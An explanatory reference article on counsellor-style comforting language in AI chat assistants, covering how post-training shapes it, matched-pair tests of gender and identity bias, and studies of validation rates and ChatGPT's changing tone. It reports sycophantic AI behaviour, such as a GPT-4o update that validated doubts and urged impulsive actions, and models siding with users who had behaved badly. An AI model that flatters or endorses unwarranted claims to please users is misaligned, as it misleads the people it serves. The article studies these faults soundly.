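# Therapy-style language in AI assistants, and how it varies with the user's sex or identity

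## What is therapy-style language in a chatbot, and how is a chatbot trained?

A chat assistant is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these programs for recipes and computer code, and also write to them about quarrels, break-ups and sleepless nights. When a user describes a quarrel, an assistant often replies somewhat like a counsellor, by naming a feeling, saying that the feeling makes sense, and reassuring the user. Researchers study this style because comforting a user can turn into agreeing with them, and because an assistant may comfort one user but correct another who did the same thing.

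Linguists use the word "register" for a variety of language that goes with a situation or purpose. A lawyer, for example, uses one register to write a contract and another to talk to a baby. In the therapeutic register, which borrows from counselling, the writer replies by naming the other person's feelings, validating them, offering reassurance, and inviting the person to say more.

### The parts of the register

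Several research groups have broken supportive replies into separate moves. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten, each of which a reader can find in specific words of a reply. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark in which people and language models complete the same supportive conversations, lists fifteen. The table shows seven moves that matter for therapy-style language, with phrases from the two lists.

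| Move | What the writer does | Example | Source of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the feeling | Puts a word to the emotion behind the story | "It sounds like you're feeling really overwhelmed by your workload" | *HEART* |
| Validating | Treats the feeling as understandable | "You're not overreacting" | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
| Normalising | Tells the person that others feel or face the same | "Many people go through similar challenges" | *HEART* |
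| Reassuring | Predicts that things will get better | "You are going to get through this" | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
| Reframing | Offers another way to see the event | "that was out of your control" | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
| Asking an open question | Invites the person to go on | "How are you feeling?" | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
| Suggesting professional help | Points to a therapist or similar | "see a therapist" | Gueorguieva and colleagues |

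These moves overlap. Gueorguieva and colleagues put validating and normalising a feeling in one category. *HEART* separates them, but its example of validation tells the person that sadness is "completely normal". Counts of "validation" are therefore hard to compare across studies.

The moves also tend to come in a fixed order. Gueorguieva and colleagues had three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and a group of paid writers with a background in psychology answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The typical model reply restated the user's story and validated the feeling, sometimes several times, before giving advice and information. This sequence appeared in 88% to 92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. Open questions were rare in the models' replies. Even the model that used them most included one in only about 11% of its replies. These models are now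 old, but the finding matters for defining therapy-style language, because a chatbot can sound like a counsellor without using the open questions that counsellors rely on to learn about a person.

### Where the moves come from

Reflection, or reflective listening, means telling a client what feeling the listener has heard. Counsellors owe the technique largely to the American psychologist Carl Rogers. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) asked counsellors to create a warm atmosphere in which clients could voice any attitude, and to convey understanding by reflecting and clarifying those attitudes. The acceptance this expresses "involves neither approval nor disapproval". Rogers also told counsellors to refrain from questioning, advice, persuasion and reassurance. By that standard, at least half of the table above is not Rogerian. A chatbot that promises a user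 better days and then lists three things to try, for example, is giving both reassurance and advice.

In *Empathic*, a later paper, Rogers recalled getting the idea of reflecting feelings from a social worker, and coming to cringe at the word once people had reduced the whole approach to a technique, or to repeating a client's last words. The paper gives an example of what the caricature misses. A man in a group speaks vaguely ill of his father. The group's leader suggests that he is angry, and he says no. The leader asks if he is dissatisfied, and he says perhaps. When the leader suggests that he is disappointed, the man agrees at once and begins to talk. On this account, naming a feeling is a guess that the other person can correct. A reply that names the feeling and moves straight on to advice leaves no room for the correction.

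Reframing comes from the cognitive therapies, which ask people to test their interpretation of an event. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, scores validation out of ten, on a scale based partly on the six levels described by Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy. A reply that only shows presence scores about 2, one that reflects the emotion accurately about 4, and one that validates the feeling in light of the user's own situation about 7. The highest scores go to replies that speak to the user as an equal and not as a fragile patient. "Your feelings are valid" is probably the phrase most people associate with therapy-style language, but it would score poorly on its own.

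### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A supportive reply can do three separate things that readers easily confuse: soothe, reframe and endorse. Soothing eases the person's distress, reframing changes how the person sees the situation, and endorsing means agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring scheme on this division, and the definitions here closely follow that paper's.

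In a constructed example, a user writes: "I read my partner's messages last night while they were asleep. They've been cold with me for weeks, so they're obviously hiding something. I feel sick about it."

An informational reply might read: "Reading someone's messages without permission is usually a breach of trust, and in some places it can break the law. If you want to talk about the past few weeks, start with what you have noticed and when it began."

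A comforting reply might be, "That sounds like a miserable few weeks, and it makes sense that you feel sick today. You don't have to settle all of this tonight."

An endorsing reply might run: "I'm so sorry. They're clearly hiding something, and after weeks of that coldness you had every right to look."

The comforting reply is emotional validation in the strict sense, because it treats the user's feeling as understandable but takes no position on whether the partner is hiding anything or whether the user should have looked. The endorsing reply treats the suspicion as fact and clears the user of blame. It also opens with sympathy, so a reader who attends only to tone could mistake the two replies for the same kind. The comforting reply would also reframe the situation if its writer added, "Coldness can have other causes, such as exhaustion or money trouble, and your partner may feel that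 last night was the bigger breach."

Some researchers use AI judges, which are language models that score or label another model's replies, to make the same distinction. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) instructs a judge to pick the more emotionally validating of two replies, and gives "that must be tough" as a typical phrase. A separate instruction covers accepting the user's framing, which means working within the question's assumptions instead of challenging them. Accepting a framing is weaker than endorsing it. For example, the informational reply above doesn't dispute that the partner has been cold, but it doesn't take anyone's side either.

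An assistant can clear a user of blame by disagreeing with them, which matters for experiments about misconduct. Suppose the user had written "I'm a terrible person for looking", and the assistant had answered "You did nothing wrong". The scheme of Chi and colleagues counts this reply towards reframing, because it contradicts the user's judgement that they are to blame. A study that measures only agreement with the user will miss such replies. The broader term "social sycophancy" covers them. It means excessive affirmation of a user's feelings, actions or self-image when the occasion calls for an honest assessment.

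### How developers make an assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training, stresses that such a model continues whatever pattern it is given. It has no fixed role as a helper, so given the message about the partner's phone, it might continue the user's story or write forum comments responding to it. Its training text presumably includes many advice columns and much writing by counsellors, so it can produce the therapeutic register as well as the others in that text.

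Post-training covers everything that turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with developers showing the model instructions paired with good answers and training it to imitate them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in May 2025 that humans or existing models write these answers for its systems. When existing models write them, a newer assistant can learn an older one's manner directly.

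The next stage is preference training, in which raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. This is quicker than writing a good reply from scratch. Besides paid annotators, developers can use Reddit upvotes or other AI systems as sources of preferences, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply raters would prefer. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A limit on how far each update can go protects the model's existing language ability.

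Developers vary this recipe. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. An AI judge can also supply the scores, using a set of written criteria called a rubric. Some companies also write long descriptions of the assistant they want. Anthropic states that post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

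For mathematics and programming, a program can also check whether the answer matches or the code runs. No existing program can check whether a reply to a grieving person was good, so training on such replies has to rely on raters' taste or on a model's imitation of that taste. *What Broke & Why* notes that such models "can be flattered, padded, and fooled". If raters like warmth, a reward model will learn to give warm replies higher scores, whether or not warmth suits the occasion.

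After training, a developer can still steer the assistant with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Even a short instruction such as "You are a caring friend" can change the tone of the assistant's replies.

### Matched pairs and cues to identity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant treats men and women alike. Real conversations will not settle the matter, since men and women may bring different troubles and describe them in different words. The usual solution is a matched pair, two prompts that are identical except for one detail:

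> I am a woman. I read my partner's messages while they were asleep. Was I wrong?
>
> I am a man. I read my partner's messages while they were asleep. Was I wrong?

The actor is the person whose conduct is in question, who here is also the user. The partner is the other party and never speaks to the model. The prompts say "partner" because "husband" and "wife" would change the partner's sex along with the user's, and nobody could tell which change affected the reply. The researcher scores the replies to both prompts for comfort, blame or whatever else is being studied. The gender gap is the woman's score minus the man's.

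Assistants choose their words partly at random and will answer the same question differently on different tries, so a study needs more than one reply to each prompt. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, sampled three replies to every prompt and used five variants of every cue. With seven models and 1,666 questions, this came to more than ten million replies.

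The design comes from audit studies in the social sciences, in which researchers send out the same application under different names and compare the number of replies. As in those studies, a difference shows bias only if the right answer does not depend on the detail that changed. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, met this condition for salary advice by putting the job, location, education and experience into every prompt, so that race and sex were not legitimate reasons for the advice to differ. The condition is harder to meet for tone, because people can reasonably disagree about whether two users in the same situation need the same amount of comfort.

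A model can pick up a user's identity in several ways. The user may state it, as Reddit posters do when they write "(23F)" for a woman of 23. A name, earlier turns in the conversation or writing style may also suggest it. For example, Tonneau and colleagues translated their prompts into African American Vernacular English, so "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". The assistant may also hold a stored profile, a short note such as "User is a Black male" that it receives with each message. Personalisation means giving a model such a profile, or the user's past conversations, to shape its replies.

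The type of cue that signals a user's gender can change a model's answer. In one case reported by Weeber and colleagues, Gemma 3, a Google model, answered "yes" to a health question when it had no information about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered "no" to women, men and non-binary people alike. When the prompt gave the user's name instead, it answered "yes" only for the man's name. When the cue was an earlier conversation, it answered "yes" to everyone. A researcher would therefore have found a difference between women and men by testing only names, but not by testing only first-person statements.

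Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, across 14.8 million prompts. They measured how far each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave without a cue. The shifts for Black and white users were nearly identical when the type of cue stayed the same, with a correlation of about 0.98 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation fell to about 0.66 when the group stayed the same but the type of cue changed. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white ones. These results cover only yes-or-no answers and dollar figures, and warmth could behave differently. Still, they are a reason to check which cue produced any matched-pair result. Explicit statements are the easiest cue to write and, in the tests by Weeber and colleagues, tended to produce larger differences than implicit cues. They are also less common in real use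 than names or earlier conversation, so an experiment that opens with "I am a woman" may overstate the gap that ordinary users experience.

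## How much do chatbots comfort people, and do they do it unasked?

Most measurements of comfort come from experiments in which researchers ask a model to be supportive, then compare its replies with ones people wrote for the same situation. These experiments show how much comfort a model gives when the situation calls for it, but not whether it also comforts people who only want an answer. Many complaints about ChatGPT in early 2026 were about this unrequested comfort.

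### Replies to people who want support

For *HEART*, researchers at the health-care company Hippocratic AI and three universities took 300 conversations, most of them from a collection in which one crowdworker described a problem and another, who had been briefly trained, offered support. They cut off each conversation just after the person in distress spoke. Three people, drawn from a pool of 12 that included clinicians, and 16 models then wrote the next message. Raters who did not know the source preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties.

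An AI classifier, whose labels mostly matched those of human annotators, then sorted the messages into 15 counselling strategies, including sharing information, suggesting options and making a plan together as well as comforting strategies. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. People combined validation with reframing and with encouragement to take charge, and changed their tone as the other person's mood changed. The gap between a group's most-used and least-used strategy is a rough measure of how little each group varied its strategies. It was 60 percentage points for people, 71 for Meta's Llama models, 76 for Google's Gemini models, and 80 for both the GPT and the Claude models.

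Different instructions may explain part of this contrast. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to act as supportive listeners and acknowledge feelings, while their instructions to the human writers emphasized natural speech and respect for boundaries. A model that acknowledges feelings in nearly every message is therefore partly following its instructions.

The instructions explain less of the responses in 20 conversations that the researchers rewrote to make the person angry or scornful of help. The models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations, while human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary. Reassuring someone who has just rejected reassurance suggests that the models were repeating a pattern more than responding to what the person needed.

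In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies to someone who had received one of six abusive comments on social media, three mild (such as "You are an idiot") and three severe (such as "You deserve to die"). The 604 members of the public wrote one reply each, advising an imaginary friend, and 216 mental health professionals each wrote three as if to a patient. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the other 2,400.

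A word-counting program scored how positive the language was on a 100-point scale. The models averaged about 77, the professionals about 27 and the public about 26. The program counts cheerful words no matter whom they address, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more warmth toward the user. In one sample reply, GPT-4o drafted a polite answer for the user to send to the harasser, ending "Wishing you a wonderful day!" Drafts like that probably account for some of the gap.

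The study also measured emotional validation directly, in two ways. First, GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 7, including its own, and gave the models an average of 5.9 and the professionals 2.4. Then 431 people imagined being the target of the abuse and rated a selection of the replies, in which GPT-4o was the only model included. They rated validation at 5.25 for GPT-4o and 4.07 for the professionals, a gap about a third as large. The gap was smaller mostly because people found more validation in the professionals' replies than GPT-4o did. The two ratings used different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but the human ratings are the safer guide to how the replies come across.

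Readers also felt more heard after GPT-4o's replies (5.43 out of 7) than after those of the professionals (4.15) or the public (4.39). But a single written message is an awkward test of a counsellor. One professional proposed to "process together how this comment has made you feel", which helps little unless a second message follows. GPT-4o's replies needed no follow-up, and the models gave far more advice, averaging 5.6 coping strategies per reply against 1.3 for people. The result held when Bergner and colleagues controlled for length, but a reader may feel heard partly because a reply is thorough.

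The models' comfort also barely changed with the severity of the abuse. GPT-4o rated their validation at 5.88 for mild comments, such as telling someone to get lost, and 5.96 for severe ones, such as telling someone to die. The professionals' score rose from 2.21 to 2.67, and the public's from 2.38 to 2.81.

Comforting everyone the same way can go wrong at either end of that range. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) compared how often human and model replies to people in distress contained misguided positivity, such as ill-timed optimism or talk of growth. Models produced it more often than people did, in about half of their replies to mild cases and four in five of their replies to severe ones. This suggests that models asked for support often respond with optimism. That is a narrower fault than comforting too much, since a reply can validate a person's grief without trying to cheer them up.

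### How ChatGPT's tone changed

The models in these experiments were fixed versions, but the ChatGPT that people use changed its manner several times in under a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, that made it more flattering to users. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and attributed this partly to a change in reward signals. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

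In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the complaints reversed. The Star's opinion column *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) described the new tone as "frostier" and quoted a regular user who missed the old one's "warmth and understanding". OpenAI soon adjusted GPT-5 because users found it too formal. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

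When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis, but also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

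The users could still be right despite these results. The system prompt told all three models to be warm, which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface rather than ChatGPT. The scoring tool belongs to the first author's company, which has not yet validated it against human experts. Every average was close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to score higher than another. The study does make it less likely that GPT-5's generation had lost the ability to comfort people when asked.

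OpenAI nevertheless moved further towards warmth. Its *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, announced a model that was "warmer by default" and compared its replies with GPT-5's. When a stressed user asked for relaxation tips, GPT-5 went straight to a list of exercises. GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of the two new versions, first wrote "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal" and then gave a similar list. The reassurance fitted the user's mention of stress, but the user had asked for tips.

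Another pair of replies answered a user who had spilled coffee before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. Even the supposedly cold GPT-5 began with "Oof, that's such a gut-punch feeling" and an apology. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the slower version, wrote "You're rattled", added that the user's brain was turning a mishap into a character flaw, and ended with "Take a breath. You're good." OpenAI presented this as an improvement, but less than four months later it was removing very similar phrases.

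GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December 2025. It was meant to keep GPT-5.1's warmer tone, according to release notes reproduced in Devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse* (2025). Some users thought it had lost that tone. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* quoted one who called it "Boring. No spark." In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user praised the older model for its emotional support and warm, steady tone.

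Others complained of too much comfort. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* described Reddit users who felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. ChatGPT told them to take a breath or to "stop spiraling", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Both sets of complaints can be true, because a reply can lack humour and friendliness and still treat the user as someone who needs calming down.

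Neither set shows how often the behaviour occurred. People who are content with a reply rarely post about it, and TechRadar noted that the critics might be a vocal minority of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Even if only one reply in a hundred had told users to breathe, that could have filled many forum threads. But the complaints show that unasked comfort annoyed some people enough to make them leave ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the complaints seriously. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reported that an update on 10 February 2026 was meant to make the tone more measured. OpenAI released a new model three weeks later.

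### The San Francisco question

OpenAI conceded in its announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026) that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem "cringe" and could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It said the new model would cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." It illustrated the change with both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". The question hints at disappointment, but the user doesn't say they feel defective or want consoling.

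| Part of the reply | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Many people struggle there, and "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them" |
| Causes in the city | More men than women, long working hours, people about to move away, dating apps | Constant comparison, emotional guardedness, people about to move away, dating apps |
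| Causes in the user's own conduct | Perhaps picking unavailable partners, keeping to a narrow circle or looking in the wrong places | None suggested |
| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure" |
| Ending | Asks for the user's age range, what they are looking for and what keeps going wrong | Asks which of four dating problems fits |

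OpenAI says the newer model, GPT-5.3, "jumps straight into the answer" without first saying "You're not broken." This is a better opening, because that line addresses a fear the user never expressed and may create it. GPT-5.3's first sentence is about people in general, so a user without that fear can ignore it.

GPT-5.3 still reassures the user, however. Its first sentence says that the problem is normal and that nothing is wrong with the people who have it, which is the same message as before but in the third person. The reply later suggests that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people", and it ends by attributing the problem to some mix of city culture, timing, chance and the people the user meets. GPT-5.2 had at least raised the possibility that the user was choosing badly or looking in the wrong places. The newer reply therefore sounds less like a therapist but clears the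 user of responsibility more completely. A study that counted only stock phrases would record an improvement and miss the shift in blame.

OpenAI chose this single pair of replies to advertise a product and gave no rates, so the pair can't establish how either model usually behaves. The two models may also have had different information about the user. GPT-5.3's reply mentions that the user is moving to New York soon and refers to how they talk about relationships. Neither detail is in the question, so the model presumably drew on stored information about the user. GPT-5.2's reply shows no sign that it had access to the same information.

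### Measuring comfort that nobody requested

Measuring how often chatbots offer comfort unasked requires counting comforting replies from a model that hasn't been told to be kind. Chi and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model later than GPT-5.3. They took nearly 3,000 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums, and left out any post that used words such as "venting" or "advice". The model answered each post three times, once with no added instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

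Two AI judges checked the replies for three soothing behaviours: validating the feeling, calming the person and affirming their worth. Each appeared in 80% to 93% of the replies. Behaviours that the study classed as reframing appeared in 68% to 85%, and those it classed as endorsing appeared in 19% to 40%. Two clinically trained raters also scored a sample of the replies, and the AI judges agreed well with them on soothing.

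The percentages combine all three conditions, and the friend and therapist instructions both made replies more soothing, so the rates for the uninstructed model are probably somewhat lower. They are still unlikely to be low, because soothing was so common overall that replies differed mainly in how strongly they soothed rather than in whether they did. The model also soothed more when people were venting than when they wanted advice.

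This is good evidence that a recent model comforts distressed people without being told to. It doesn't show whether the complaint about GPT-5.2 is justified, because that came from people who said they weren't distressed. To test the complaint, researchers would need to collect replies to a large sample of ordinary questions, such as ones about tax or train times, and count how many told the user to breathe or assured them that nothing was wrong with them.

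The same pattern appears in conversations that people chose to have with chatbots. *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined participants' chat transcripts alongside their diaries. When participants described a difficulty, the chatbots often reflected the feeling back and then called it "very common", "completely normal" or "totally understandable". Some participants wrote in their diaries that they felt validated. Because they had gone to the chatbot for emotional support, few of them would have considered the comfort uninvited.

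Anthropic's models resemble OpenAI's newer ones when playing the supporter in a conversation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored simulated support conversations on components such as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more and giving advice. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average for overall empathy (11.58), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11.49), GPT-5.1 (11.27) and GPT-4o (8.57). GPT-4o gave more advice than the other three and did less to encourage the person to say more. On this evidence, the later models sound more like a counsellor than GPT-4o did, even though users mourned GPT-4o for its warmth. The AI replies were also much more similar to one another than the human replies were.

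*HEART* compares how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models comfort people, but not how often they do it. Its AI judges preferred Gemini's replies in 45% of comparisons, against 86% for GPT-5 and 53% for the best human replies. Different companies' models evidently differ in how well they comfort people, even when given the same instruction.

All of these figures apply only to particular versions, which keep changing. On 23 November 2026, MacRumors reported that OpenAI was bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol adjusted for everyday conversation to ChatGPT. The rates for GPT-5.6 may not apply to it. Views of comforting language have changed quickly before, as when GPT-5.1's "Take a breath" went from a selling point to an embarrassment within four months.

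## Does training on human preferences teach models to comfort?

A recent comparison of models at each stage of training suggests that most of the comforting style appears before preference training begins. Researchers most often blame preference training for chatbots that flatter and soothe, on the theory that the assistant picks up the raters' liking for warmth. That theory is mathematically plausible, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

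### How a slight preference can become a habit

A reward model gives every reply a score, r. Developers usually fit these scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters will choose one reply over the other:

> P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

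Training then pushes the assistant towards high scores, but subtracts a penalty that grows as its replies move away from those of the model it started as. A number called beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. The best balance between score and penalty has an exact form:

> new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the sum of "original probability × exp(r / β)" over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the scores affect the new probabilities more. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model, is based on the same two formulas.

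Suppose raters compare comforting replies with plain ones that are equally good in every other way, and choose the comforting reply 55% of the time. That rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a comforting reply by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model comforted users in 20% of its replies, training raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.86, so the trained model comforts users in about 65% of its replies.

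The result depends heavily on β. Training on the same raters' choices would raise the share of comforting replies from 20% to only 23% with β at 1, but to 93% with β at 0.05. Nearly every user would then get the comforting style, although raters chose the plain reply 45% of the time.

The illustration gives every comforting reply the same advantage, whatever the user asked. A real reward model can learn that raters want comfort after a bereavement but not in answer to a tax question, and training would then increase comfort mainly where people like it. The illustration also assumes that the scores match the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the best balance, though developers may stop well before that point. Finally, it treats comfort as the only difference between replies, but a real score also reflects accuracy, length and many other qualities, which can outweigh comfort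 or happen to accompany it. The 65% shows why a preference that looks negligible in a table of ratings could still matter, but it is not a forecast, because of these simplifications.

### What raters chose

An early test of the preference explanation examined agreement with users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed that five assistants of the time adapted their answers to the user. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, a model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

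The researchers then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public collection of ratings from Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the part in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of these features. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a large preference model trained on the same data.

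Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the illustration is a fairly strong preference for this collection. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because the preference model rewarded several qualities at once.

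Comfort itself is the subject of a later benchmark. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. They treat sycophancy as doing too much to protect the user's face, and measure four ways of doing it:

- validating the user's emotions
- making gentle suggestions where the user may need clear guidance
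- accepting the user's framing of the problem
- taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is

GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user, and matched the majority view of three human annotators on 88% of a sample of 150. Its instructions define validation by phrases such as "That must be challenging", so the measure is close to what this reference calls emotional validation, but it doesn't cover whether the comfort was needed.

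The benchmark includes 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. The human answers contained validation 22% of the time, while answers from 11 models contained it 72% of the time on average. The models' rates ranged from 51% for a Qwen model to 81% for a small Llama model. Both people and models validated most when the question was about a romantic relationship.

A second set consists of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. The top human comments validated the poster's feelings in 7% of cases, and the models did so about 50 percentage points more often. The forum's bluntness accounts for some of that gap, since its users come to deliver a verdict. But Gemini 1.5 Flash validated these posters in only 6% of its replies, compared with 74%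 on the general advice questions. A chat model can therefore comfort people often in general but rarely when they have behaved badly.

To test whether models take sides consistently, Cheng and colleagues used 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. On average, the models' one-word verdicts cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. The rewritten stories may read differently from real posts, but a difference in moral standards between the models and the forum can't easily explain why the models cleared both people.

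To investigate why models comfort people much more than human advisers do, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets that developers use for preference training. Emotional validation appeared in 38% of the replies that raters preferred and 33% of those they rejected. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that preferred replies also used more tentative language. But the preferred replies were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing, or to offer only ways of coping when the user could change the situation.

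A gap of 5 points is small, but it is about the size the illustration assumed. If the two replies in each pair were independent, the comforting reply would have won about 55% of the pairs in which only one reply was comforting. That could be enough to produce a habit of comforting, according to the formula.

Raters may not have been rewarding the comfort itself. In most of this data, the researchers compared the highest-scoring reply to a question with the lowest-scoring one, and such replies tend to differ in many ways. They also compared simple averages, which don't adjust for those differences. A longer, more careful reply has more room for a kind sentence, so raters who wanted only thorough advice could have produced the same gap.

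### Comforting a user is not agreeing with them

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about preference data in a study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. Their AI judge therefore labels the claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types, and rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. They define "inappropriate agreement" as failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In two checks, the judge's decisions matched those of human experts about 92% and 93% of the time.

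The researchers applied this judge to 41,783 graded examples from three datasets of human preferences. The table shows how often the reply people preferred was more agreeable than the one they rejected.

| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
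| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and that much of it is appropriate. Raters who prefer a reply that agrees with a correct statement are rewarding accuracy. When users made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

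Both conclusions need qualifying. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The formula shows that a 59% win rate does not necessarily have a weak effect. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a much larger gap than for valid factual claims. It led by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Claims about who behaved badly in a quarrel belong to this category, so the reassuring overall result may not hold for the conversations where people most often receive comfort.

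The difference between collections may come from the situation in which raters judged the replies. Someone who votes in Chatbot Arena is usually judging a reply to their own message, and may not like being told they misjudged a friend. The Community Alignment project asked annotators to compare replies as part of research on differing values, which may have made them more detached. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it. The conversations in the three collections also differ.

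Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears once comfort and agreement are separated. *ELEPHANT* reports that preference data reward social sycophancy, while the Meta study plays this down. In one of the Meta study's examples, a model reply comforts the user without agreeing to their plan. The user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several accounts. The reply tells the user "I'm sorry about your daughter" and adds that the anger makes sense. It then explains that posting from several accounts would be faking reviews, and suggests one honest review and a report to the housing authorities.

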